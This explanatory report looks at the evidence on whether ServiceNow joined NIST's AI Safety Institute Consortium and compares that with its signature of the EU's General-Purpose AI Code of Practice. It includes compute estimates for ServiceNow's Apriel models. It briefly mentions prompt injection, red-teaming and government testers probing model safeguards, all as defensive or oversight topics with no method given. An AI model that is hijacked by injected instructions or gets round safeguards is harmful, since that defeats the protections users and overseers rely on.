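# ServiceNow and the US NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

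## What the consortium is and what its members agree to, 2023 to 2026

ServiceNow is a US company that sells business software and builds AI models. It is unclear whether it ever belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which NIST runs, because it is not on the February 2024 list of inaugural members or the list NIST updated on October 20, 2026.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards. It assembled the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies, for joint research on AI measurement and safety. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and changed its scope.

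### From executive order to launch

The consortium grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. Three days later, NIST (2023) called for collaborators and listed its tasks under the order, including guidance on watermarking and authenticating content, benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, test environments, and a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. NIST said it would rely heavily on industry and other outsiders for this work. The consortium was to be a core part of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST that the government had just announced at the UK's AI Safety Summit.

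The formal terms are in a Federal Register notice of the same date, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). The consortium's stated aim was a "new measurement science" for AI, meaning tested techniques and metrics that let different organizations compare results across different systems. The notice set out nine lines of work. Several concerned the dangers of AI: benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, methods for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and secure development of models with both civilian and military uses. Others were closer to ordinary standards work, such as criteria for workforce skills and tools for authenticating digital content.

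NIST received more than 600 letters of interest by January 15, 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On February 8, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium, which by NIST's count had more than 200 members. About a third of the applicants were therefore members at the start, so evidence that a company applied would not show that it joined.

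### How an organization joins

An organization applies by submitting a letter of interest. The letter gives an address and a contact, and describes what role the organization would play, what expertise it would bring, and what products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST tells applicants to leave out proprietary information because it will not treat anything in the letter as proprietary. On its current application page, NIST estimates that the letter takes about five minutes to complete, and an applicant that has not yet chosen a project team can enter "UNKNOWN".

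NIST takes complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, it then screens and verifies all applicants under its own internal procedures before inviting them to sign anything. The FAQs do not give the criteria. Foreign organizations may apply, but individuals may not, because only legal entities can be members.

A successful applicant becomes a member by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The person who signs must have the authority to legally bind the organization. NIST may let organizations that cannot lawfully enter into a CRADA take part under a separate agreement.

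The CRADA must also name every person who will take part. Under the current FAQs, this includes people who help informally or temporarily, and even those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. To add someone, the organization needs an amendment, and the new person cannot start until NIST has returned the fully signed copy. The signed CRADA is therefore a much firmer record of a company's membership than a logo on a web page.

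### What a member owes, and what it does not

The 2023 notice set out four kinds of contribution:

- technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas, from AI safety and red-teaming to psychometrics and economic analysis
- models, data or products that help demonstrate ways to build safe and trustworthy AI using the AI RMF
- infrastructure for consortium projects
- space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences

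NIST did not expect every member to supply all four. Its call for collaborators referred to "combinations of expertise, products, data and models", and the membership has always included advocacy groups and professional bodies that have no model to offer. ServiceNow has both products and models, so it could contribute in several ways, and membership alone would not show which contributions it had made.

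The notice mentions no fee and no procedure for leaving. NIST's older FAQs refer members to the CRADA itself on inventions and other intellectual property. The notice cites the statute that governs all CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, which sets some of the terms. A federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to the joint work but may not pay a non-federal partner. The government keeps a paid-up license to use inventions that come out of the research, and the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that a partner shares under the agreement. The protection for trade secrets begins with the agreement, which is presumably why NIST warns applicants to keep secrets out of the letter.

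Members agree to help with shared research. The notice sets no rules for how they build, test or sell their own systems. The EU's Code of Practice, which ServiceNow has signed, does concern how a company handles its own models. NIST has no regulatory power over AI companies, and no company needs to join the consortium in order to sell AI. The wording that members must now use in public includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and does not endorse any product or service used in it.

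In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) also distinguished membership from the agreements that give the government early access to leading AI models. Those agreements are memorandums of understanding with a few partners, including frontier AI laboratories. They provide privileged access to models before and after release, and waive terms of service so that government testers can try to break the safeguards. The consortium CRADA, which covered more than 290 organizations according to the slides, is in a separate category with agreements for sharing benchmarks and data. A company could therefore belong to the consortium without the government testing its models.

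### What the group had done by December 2024

Members met in person for the first time on December 7, 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then the consortium had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. It had also organized its research into five areas: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

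Members presented three developments. One was a voluntary template for organizations to report how they manage risk under the Generative AI Profile, the companion to the AI RMF that the 2023 order had called for. Members also reported on how to evaluate whether a foundation model (a large model on which others build products) could help someone do harm with chemical or biological agents, covering capability assessment, threat modeling and evaluation methods. On the last topic, safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service, they mostly described the difficulties and next steps.

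This is modest output for ten months and 290 organizations, though the public record may understate it. The 2023 notice promised that the work would be "open and transparent". In 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said it was unclear what the group had been doing, because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, because NIST did publish its summary of the plenary. But the summary does not identify the members behind any of the three projects, so it does not show what, if anything, a particular company did.

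The consortium had "more than 200" members at its launch and "more than 290" by the plenary, so dozens of organizations probably joined during 2024, after NIST had published its inaugural list. By December NIST had closed the consortium to new members. It expected to take applications again in 2025, but did not publicly call for new members until May 2026.

### The new name and scope of 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the consortium when he took office in January 2025, and later that year his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center still tests models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but the March 2026 slides also list promoting the adoption of US AI and tracking competition with China among its tasks.

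On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. NIST announced that it would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", including the promotion of US-made AI, and said the new name reflected broader goals. In the accompanying Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) cited a 2020 statute on AI research, Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and America's AI Action Plan, the White House policy document of July 2025. The plan is the most direct cause of the change. Ten months before NIST adopted the shorter name, the plan recommended that the government convene "the NIST AI Consortium" to build measurement science that would promote the development of AI.

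Six task groups now carry the work:

- **Testing and evaluation "zero drafts"**: early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its requirements, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies.
- **Annotation for AI risks and validity**: tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in an existing NIST evaluation program called ARIA.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods**: a ranked list of the gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
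- **BENGAL**: work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models.
- **Documentation cards**: standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security**: a restart of the earlier group on this subject.

FedScoop treated the renaming as part of a broader move away from safety under Trump. The list of groups only partly supports this, since it still includes chemical and biological risk, and at least two of the other groups study ways AI systems fail or cause harm. Changes in the expertise NIST seeks from applicants are stronger evidence. Seven of the 17 areas of expertise in the 2023 notice are missing from the current application page: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming,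 socio-technical methods and fairness. The page adds one area, security vulnerabilities. An organization whose main strength is AI safety can still join, but it would have to describe that strength in other terms.

Since October the page has also invited help with the development of "super intelligence". The new term does not reflect a major change of mission. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of AI. CAISI also seems to have changed its name again. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, was about a Commerce Department division called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,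 whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The amendment and the one approved statement

Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but NIST's announcement said that they "must sign" an amendment accepting the changes. The Federal Register notice said only that NIST might ask them to sign one. The July FAQs suggest that the announcement was closer to what happened, since NIST had by then sent draft amendments to every original member with an active CRADA. NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026.

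The list of October 20, 2026 has about 190 names, down from the 280 or more organizations that NIST claimed in May. NIST has not explained the drop. Members that never signed the amendment could account for much of it, as could mergers or agreements that had already lapsed. An organization missing from the October list may still have been a member in 2024.

The amendment also restricts what members may say. It contains one approved public statement, in which a member says it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium on a new measurement science for AI, adds the disclaimer about products and endorsements, and refers readers to the two Federal Register notices. Members may repost NIST's own announcements. They must send NIST a draft of anything longer, such as an opinion article, for clearance. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the approved wording.

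A current member that says little about the consortium may therefore just be keeping to its contract. But the restriction comes from the 2026 amendment, so it doesn't explain silence in 2024 as well, when other companies were free to welcome their membership in press releases and some did.

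## What the record shows about ServiceNow and US federal AI policy

Neither NIST nor ServiceNow is known to have said that the company joined the consortium. The evidence is mainly two NIST member lists, more than two and a half years apart, and ServiceNow's own documents about its work on responsible AI. This evidence suggests that ServiceNow did not join, but does not rule it out.

### The two member lists

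ServiceNow is not among the roughly 220 inaugural members on NIST's list, which is dated February 7, 2024, the day before the consortium's official launch. ServiceNow's *Annual Report 2024* lists Oracle, SAP, Salesforce and Workday among the application vendors the company competes with. Salesforce and Workday were inaugural members, but Oracle and SAP, like ServiceNow, were not.

NIST marked five of the inaugural members as provisional, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. NIST did not explain the term on the list, but these organizations had presumably not finished their paperwork. If ServiceNow had been close to signing in early February, NIST could have listed it as provisional too.

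Other organizations joined later, so the February list is an incomplete record of who belonged in 2024. It omits the law firm Clifford Chance, which announced that it had joined after the launch; Queen Mary University of London, which announced in 2024 that it was taking part; and Infosys, an Indian IT services company that describes itself as an inaugural member. Infosys may be using "inaugural" loosely, or NIST may have added it to the first group after publishing the names.

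However, once NIST stopped taking new letters of interest, it could select only organizations that had already sent one. If ServiceNow joined during 2024, it probably applied by early that year and waited longer for admission than Salesforce or Workday did.

ServiceNow is also missing from the list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026. That list still includes Salesforce and Workday and now includes Oracle, but not SAP. On its own, ServiceNow's second absence is weak evidence about 2024, because almost 90 of the inaugural members, about two in five, are missing from the October list too. They include Accenture, AMD, Databricks, Hugging Face, Bank of America, Visa and Stanford's AI centers. A few organizations may be listed under other names, as Thomson Reuters is (under West Publishing Corporation), but that is unlikely to explain most of the absences.

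Clifford Chance is the most useful comparison because it announced its membership but is on neither list. The consortium grew from about 220 members to more than 290 during 2024, so at least 70 organizations joined late. If they dropped out at the same rate as the inaugural members, roughly 30 of them would be missing from both lists. That is few compared with the number of companies that sell AI and never joined, so if a company is on neither list and nothing else suggests that it joined, it probably didn't.

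### What could explain the absence

Four explanations fit both lists. They differ in what NIST's records from the intervening period would contain.

| Explanation | NIST's lists from mid-2024 to early 2026 | The 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow never joined | ServiceNow is absent | NIST sent no draft |
| It joined in 2024, but left or let its agreement lapse before the amendment | ServiceNow is on the earlier lists, and perhaps not on the later ones | NIST sent no draft, because only members with active agreements received one |
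| It joined in 2024 and did not sign the amendment | ServiceNow is present | NIST sent a draft, and ServiceNow did not sign it |
| It joined in 2024 and the amendment is still pending | ServiceNow is present | NIST sent a draft, and ServiceNow should reappear once both sides have signed |

The amendment column relies on NIST's account of how it sent out the drafts. The pending explanation looks the least likely of the four, since NIST had distributed the drafts by July and the list dates from late October. ServiceNow could also have first applied after May 2026 and still be waiting, but that would have no bearing on whether it was a member in 2024.

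A member list from the middle of the period could distinguish the first explanation from the other three. NIST created its member page on February 7, 2024 and has updated it since, so an archived copy from 2025 might be enough. Telling the other three apart would require the agreement itself or an answer from ServiceNow. NIST would have any signed CRADA on file, and anyone can request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

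The 2025 Global Impact Report is the best of ServiceNow's own publications to check, because ServiceNow lists it as containing data for fiscal year 2024, when the consortium launched. ServiceNow's *Global Impact Report 2024* (2024) has a section on memberships, but its data are for 2023, before the launch.

### What ServiceNow has said about itself

ServiceNow's undated white paper *The Four Essential Elements to Responsible AI Governance* does not mention the consortium, though a mention would have fitted easily into its passage on changing regulation. There, the company calls itself a founding member of the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, "alongside IBM, Meta, and others", and says it is helping to define what comes next. IBM and Meta are both on NIST's two lists.

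ServiceNow also does not mention the consortium in its *Responsible AI Guidelines 2026*, a handbook of more than 60 pages for people who use or build on its AI. The company writes that its team works closely with "external experts and the AI community" but does not name any. It published the handbook in April 2026, a month before NIST announced the amendment, so the limits on public statements cannot explain the omission.

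In its 2024 annual report, ServiceNow does not mention the consortium when describing its business or discussing the risks of AI and government sales. But annual reports are for investors, and a company has little reason to tell them about a voluntary research group. ServiceNow does list the EU AI Act among its risks because that law, unlike consortium membership, could force it to change its products or how it handles data.

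ServiceNow publicizes some of its voluntary commitments, so its silence about the consortium is somewhat more telling than silence from a company that rarely discusses such things. When it signed the EU's Code of Practice, for example, it published a post explaining what the signature meant for customers, though the post did not mention NIST or any US commitment. The silence is still weak evidence, because many members may never have issued a press release.

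No known document records a pledge by ServiceNow related to the consortium. Salesforce, by comparison, made a fairly soft commitment of its own. It announced that NIST had selected it for the inaugural class and said it looked forward to taking part in working groups, hosting meetings and contributing its expertise in building and deploying AI. Because members chose what to offer, even proof that ServiceNow had joined would not show what it had promised to do.

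### Use of NIST's risk framework

ServiceNow's best-documented connection to NIST is its use of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Any company can use the framework without joining the consortium or telling NIST, so ServiceNow's use of it is not evidence of membership.

The white paper has the most concrete account. ServiceNow's internal Digital Technology AI Council, made up of developers, architects, project managers, compliance staff and executives, designed a process for delivering AI systems. The company then mapped the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and the international AI management standard ISO 42001 onto its own requirements, which contain 44 control objectives (statements of what a safeguard should achieve). It built the corresponding controls into its software development tools and applies the process to systems it buys as well as those it builds.

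This goes well beyond citing a framework, but it is not clear that the same 44 objectives govern the language models ServiceNow develops for customers. The paper comes from the part of the company that runs its internal technology, and one stated aim is to make AI work for ServiceNow's employees.

ServiceNow also describes a testing process for AI systems it labels high risk, which it says aligns with the AI RMF and the EU AI Act. Testers first work out how a system could fail, for example through hostile prompts, misuse or a gradual change in the model's behavior. They then manipulate its inputs, measure its accuracy for different subgroups, and check for failures in features such as its defenses against made-up answers. Finally, they judge errors by their consequences as well as their frequency. The tests are sensible, but the claim of alignment is ServiceNow's own, and NIST does not certify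 companies against the AI RMF.

The 2026 guidelines use the framework much less. ServiceNow links to it twice as a resource, once in the introduction and once in a list of transparency materials that also includes ServiceNow's product documentation. Most of the practical content is checklists and worksheets for teams, with questions such as whether a person can pause an AI agent or what the worst outcome of an error would be. ServiceNow does not match these to the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It also calls much of the guidelines "aspirational", so their statements may not all describe current practice.

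Some of the company's other references to the AI RMF are closer to marketing. In a post on ServiceNow's website, Ashley Snyder explains how model cards, short documents on a model's uses and limits, fit with the framework. In another, Anthony JC recommends the AI RMF as a foundation for managing AI risk and pairs it with a ServiceNow product. The company sells software for compliance, risk management and AI governance, so it benefits when customers adopt a framework that gives them more to document and track. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but the posts are part of selling a product rather than advising the government on what the framework should contain.

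### Advice to the government

There is little evidence that ServiceNow has advised the federal government on AI in its own name. The company does not appear on NIST's list of organizations that commented on the agency's tasks under the 2023 executive order. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that includes ServiceNow, did comment and is on both consortium lists.

ServiceNow therefore had some indirect representation. The extent is hard to judge because a trade association's comment is a shared position and does not show what any one company asked for or objected to. BSA's membership in the consortium also does not make ServiceNow a member, since each organization signs its own CRADA.

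It is unclear whether ServiceNow filed its own comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan or in NIST's 2026 inquiry into AI agent security. In the white paper, the company refers to "engaging directly with policymakers", but does not identify an agency, filing or proposal in that passage.

The agent inquiry would have suited the company well. In the same white paper, ServiceNow treats access by AI agents as one of its two priority risks. It asks whether an agent should have an administrator's access, an ordinary user's role, or a new role designed for agents. It recommends restricting each agent's access by role, verifying its identity, logging its actions, and monitoring it continuously for anomalies and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system. NIST could use recommendations like these, but ServiceNow addressed the paper to other businesses.

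US law requires companies that lobby the federal government above certain thresholds to disclose their spending and the issues involved. Those disclosures can be checked for any lobbying by ServiceNow on AI. Its use of the AI RMF and its sales to agencies are not evidence of lobbying.

### Sales to federal agencies

ServiceNow's software sales to the federal government are much easier to document than its other dealings with it. In its annual report for 2024, the company told investors that the share of its revenue from government customers had grown over time. A "substantial majority" of its sales to US government bodies went through distributors, resellers or service partners, and its federal business depended on a small number of them. Looking only at contracts in ServiceNow's own name would therefore miss much of this business.

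ServiceNow also disclosed that it had told US government agencies about an internal investigation and its preliminary findings, and that the Justice Department had opened its own investigation. The company said it was cooperating. It warned that failing to comply with government contracting rules could lead to penalties, or to suspension or exclusion from federal business. The investigations concern how the company sells to the government and have no direct bearing on the safety of its AI.

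On September 3, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for federal agencies, announced an agreement with ServiceNow under its OneGov program. OneGov is meant to consolidate federal purchasing, and GSA (2025) linked the deal to an executive order by President Trump with the same purpose. The main discount was 70%, available until September 2028. Agencies could also buy a more basic package, ITSM Pro, at 40% off until September 2026. ITSM (IT service management) software helps an organization handle technical faults and requests from its staff. ITSM Pro includes virtual agents and predictive tools, and runs in cloud environments approved for sensitive government data.

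In its copy of the announcement, ServiceNow (2025) estimated that its AI platform could make agencies' workflows up to 30% more efficient. That figure is a projection, not a result measured at agencies that had used the software.

The agreement set prices, but agencies still had to decide whether to buy. They can buy through their existing contracts, according to *ServiceNow OneGov Offering*, an order sheet from the reseller Carahsoft. The sheet advertises IT service management (ITSM) with generative AI, at prices that expire on September 30, 2028.

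## ServiceNow's EU commitment and how it compares

ServiceNow's commitment in Europe is much easier to establish than any in the US. The company and the European Commission both confirm that it signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. The Code is a set of voluntary measures that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many products.

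The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the first public list of signatories was due on August 1, the day before the Act's duties for these models took effect. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 companies in the first group. ServiceNow almost certainly signed by early August. The Commission's list gives no individual dates, but ServiceNow calls itself one of the first signatories, and TechInformed named it as a signatory when the total was just over 25.

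The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed ServiceNow among 21 signatories in September 2026. The Commission had listed 28 in April, and has since removed eight names and added one without giving a reason. It notes a restriction only for xAI, which signed just the chapter on safety and security. ServiceNow therefore seems to have signed the whole code, although the safety chapter is optional for companies with only smaller models, and the list may not show whether such a company took it on.

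### What ServiceNow says it does and promises

In its post about signing, ServiceNow says it already keeps comprehensive model documentation, has copyright safeguards and conducts regular safety evaluations. It promises customers standardized documentation for risk assessments and audits, tracking of where training data came from, and "systematic risk assessment frameworks". It gives no deadlines and names no models. ServiceNow describes the Code as a framework for "organising and presenting" work it was already doing, so it is promising better documentation more than new safeguards.

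The signature also covers less of ServiceNow's software than the post implies. ServiceNow tells customers that Now Assist, its generative AI product, gives them AI with "verifiable governance standards". But the Code applies to companies that provide models, and ServiceNow's software runs on several models from other companies. ServiceNow's "Large Language Model v2.0" is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without fine-tuning. Another ServiceNow document lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a tool for building applications and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a prediction feature. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, but ServiceNow's signature doesn't cover how they built their models.

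### The three chapters and the law behind them

The AI Act's duties apply to a provider whether or not it signs the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers lists these duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

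The Code's transparency chapter provides a form for the documentation, and its copyright chapter sets out practical ways to meet the copyright duty. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models. Those providers must also test their models adversarially, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Other providers may sign this chapter too, but the European Commission expects them to specify which of their models it will cover, according to its *General FAQ* on signing. ServiceNow did not specify any in its post.

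A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on whether it follows the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures, and may get more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A signatory can withdraw at any time but would still have to obey the Act. For a company that has to comply anyway, signing therefore seems to reduce uncertainty without adding much work.

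During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers.

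The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler recounted in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether ServiceNow was one. The public pressure has been on bigger developers. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

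### Which chapters matter for ServiceNow's own models

The answer depends mostly on how much computation went into a model. Apriel 13B, part of ServiceNow's Apriel family of small language models, is a good test case because it runs inside Now Assist and has a detailed public model card. ServiceNow released it on September 10, 2025. The company built it by taking a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, duplicating some layers to reach 13 billion parameters, and training the result on 100 billion tokens (small chunks of text) and then on another 68 billion.

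A standard estimate of training compute, which *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also uses, is 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust it. For Apriel 13B:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (168 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP)

The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. ServiceNow's training used about an eighth of the first amount and less than a seven-hundredth of the second. But the model also builds on Mistral's earlier training, which could easily have pushed the total past 10²³. The main question is therefore whether ServiceNow counts as the provider.

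Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Mistral's training compute is not public, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* expresses the limit as a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², and ServiceNow used about 40% of that. ServiceNow probably also used less than a third of Mistral's actual compute. It would have exceeded a third only if Mistral had trained on fewer than about 550 billion tokens, and ServiceNow trained a much smaller model of its own on 4.5 trillion.

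The estimate leaves out the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. ServiceNow fine-tuned the model on about 2.7 million samples. To reach 3.3 × 10²² FLOP that way, it would have needed roughly 96,000 tokens per sample, counting repeated passes, which is unlikely. The card does not give enough detail to estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning. With that caveat, ServiceNow is probably not the provider of Apriel 13B under the guidelines, so it probably doesn't need any chapter of the Code to meet a legal duty for this model. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission judges each case individually.

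Results differ for other Apriel models. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a closely related model with the same token counts. ServiceNow's *Apriel 5B* presents a smaller model that the company itself trained on far more text. ServiceNow has not published token totals for Apriel 1.5, which builds on Mistral's Pixtral-12B, but *Apriel 1.5 15b Thinker* reports that training took seven days on 640 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs often achieve 30–40% of that.

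| Model | Basis of the estimate | ServiceNow's training compute | Likely position under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apriel 13B | 13 billion parameters, 168 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²² | Below the limit for modified models |
| Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker | 15 billion parameters, 168 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²² | Below the limit for modified models |
| Apriel 5B | 4.8 billion parameters, 4.5 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | General-purpose, with ServiceNow as provider |
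| Apriel 1.5 | 640 chips for seven days | Roughly 1–1.5 × 10²³ | Above a third of 10²³, but perhaps not above a third of Mistral's compute |

*Super Apriel* (2026) reports that ServiceNow trained a model derived from Apriel 1.6 on another 266 billion tokens. The formula gives about 2.4 × 10²² for that stage, but it fits poorly because ServiceNow mostly trained only some of the weights.

All of these estimates are far below 10²⁵, so the safety and security chapter has no practical effect on these models unless ServiceNow chose to apply it to them. The copyright chapter has the clearest effect. Apriel 5B has an open-source license, which can exempt a provider from the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but not from having a copyright policy or publishing a training summary. If ServiceNow put the model on the EU market before August 2, 2025, it has until August 2,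 2027 to comply. If ServiceNow counts as the provider of Apriel 1.5, its duties cover only its own changes and the data it added.

The transparency chapter would matter most for a general-purpose model that ServiceNow provides only as part of its paid platform. An open-source license alone would not qualify such a model for the exemption, because the weights must also be public and the model must be free of charge.

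### How the Code compares with consortium membership

| | EU Code of Practice | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart | The European Commission, through its AI Office | NIST, which is not a regulator |
| What the company owes | Documentation, copyright and, where relevant, safety measures for its own models | Contributions to shared research under its agreement with NIST |
| What outsiders can check | The signatory list, training summaries and whatever else the company publishes | The member list, and the agreement if NIST releases it |
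| What follows if the company does not deliver | Closer scrutiny, and possible fines if it has also broken the AI Act | No published penalty; any remedy would depend on the agreement |

The last row shows the most important difference. A consortium member that contributes nothing may have let NIST down, but it hasn't broken any rule about AI. A signatory that ignores the Code may also have broken the AI Act, if it has no other way of meeting its duties. But this makes the Code stronger only where the Act applies, and the Act may hardly apply to Apriel 13B.

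Consortium membership might involve ServiceNow in more work on severe risks than the Code does. The Code's safety chapter does not apply by default to models of Apriel's size, whereas any consortium member can offer to join NIST's group on chemical and biological security.

The work could overlap most in documentation, since NIST's consortium is working on documentation cards and the Code has its own form. The Apriel 13B card seems to borrow from the EU form. It lists ServiceNow as a signatory of the Code and has a "Union Market Release" field, which ServiceNow filled in with "Not enough information". Most of the card's other contents, such as the model's architecture, training data, intended uses and test results, would presumably be useful for a NIST card too, though ServiceNow does not make this link itself.

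### The commercial interest

ServiceNow promotes its AI governance software alongside its commitments. Its post on the Code mentions two such products, AI Control Tower and Now Assist Guardian. When ServiceNow announced a certificate under ISO 42001, it said it relied on "the same solutions we offer customers". Its page on responsible AI lists the company's principles and then advertises AI Control Tower. A skeptic could say that signing the Code is easy marketing, since most of the heavier duties don't apply to ServiceNow and signing helps it sell governance products, much as its posts on the AI RMF do.

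This is probably right about the company's incentives. But readers can check published documentation whatever the motive for publishing it, and the Apriel 13B card is detailed enough to be worth checking. It includes an unfavorable comparison, reporting that ServiceNow's model scored 16 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini scored 34. It also gives token counts, without which the compute estimate above would not have been possible.

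The card also contains statements that are hard to reconcile. ServiceNow says it used no "crawled or scraped data", but its training mix included web content, which someone must have collected. The company may mean only that it did no crawling itself. It also says the data came exclusively from public and synthetic sources, but mentions "internal collections" and "proprietary components". A customer or rights holder could ask about these points because they bear directly on copyright. A smaller discrepancy is that the card gives one test set 124 relevant questions in the description and 129 in the results.

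Outside reviewers at the European Open Source AI Index found the code behind another Apriel model, Apriel 1.6, well documented, but the information on its architecture and hardware incomplete. ServiceNow has also acknowledged some weaknesses itself. *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025) says that the release put performance first and that safety measures were included "but not pursued to the same depth".

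Customers can check only what ServiceNow publishes, and the Act requires little of the documentation to be public. The fuller technical file goes to the AI Office on request. Customers therefore still largely have to rely on ServiceNow's own statements about safety. The company says it regularly evaluates safety, but the Apriel 13B card includes results only for whether summaries are faithful to their sources, and none for toxicity, bias or resistance to misuse. The ISO certificate doesn't provide these results either, because it covers the company's system for managing AI, not how a particular model behaves.
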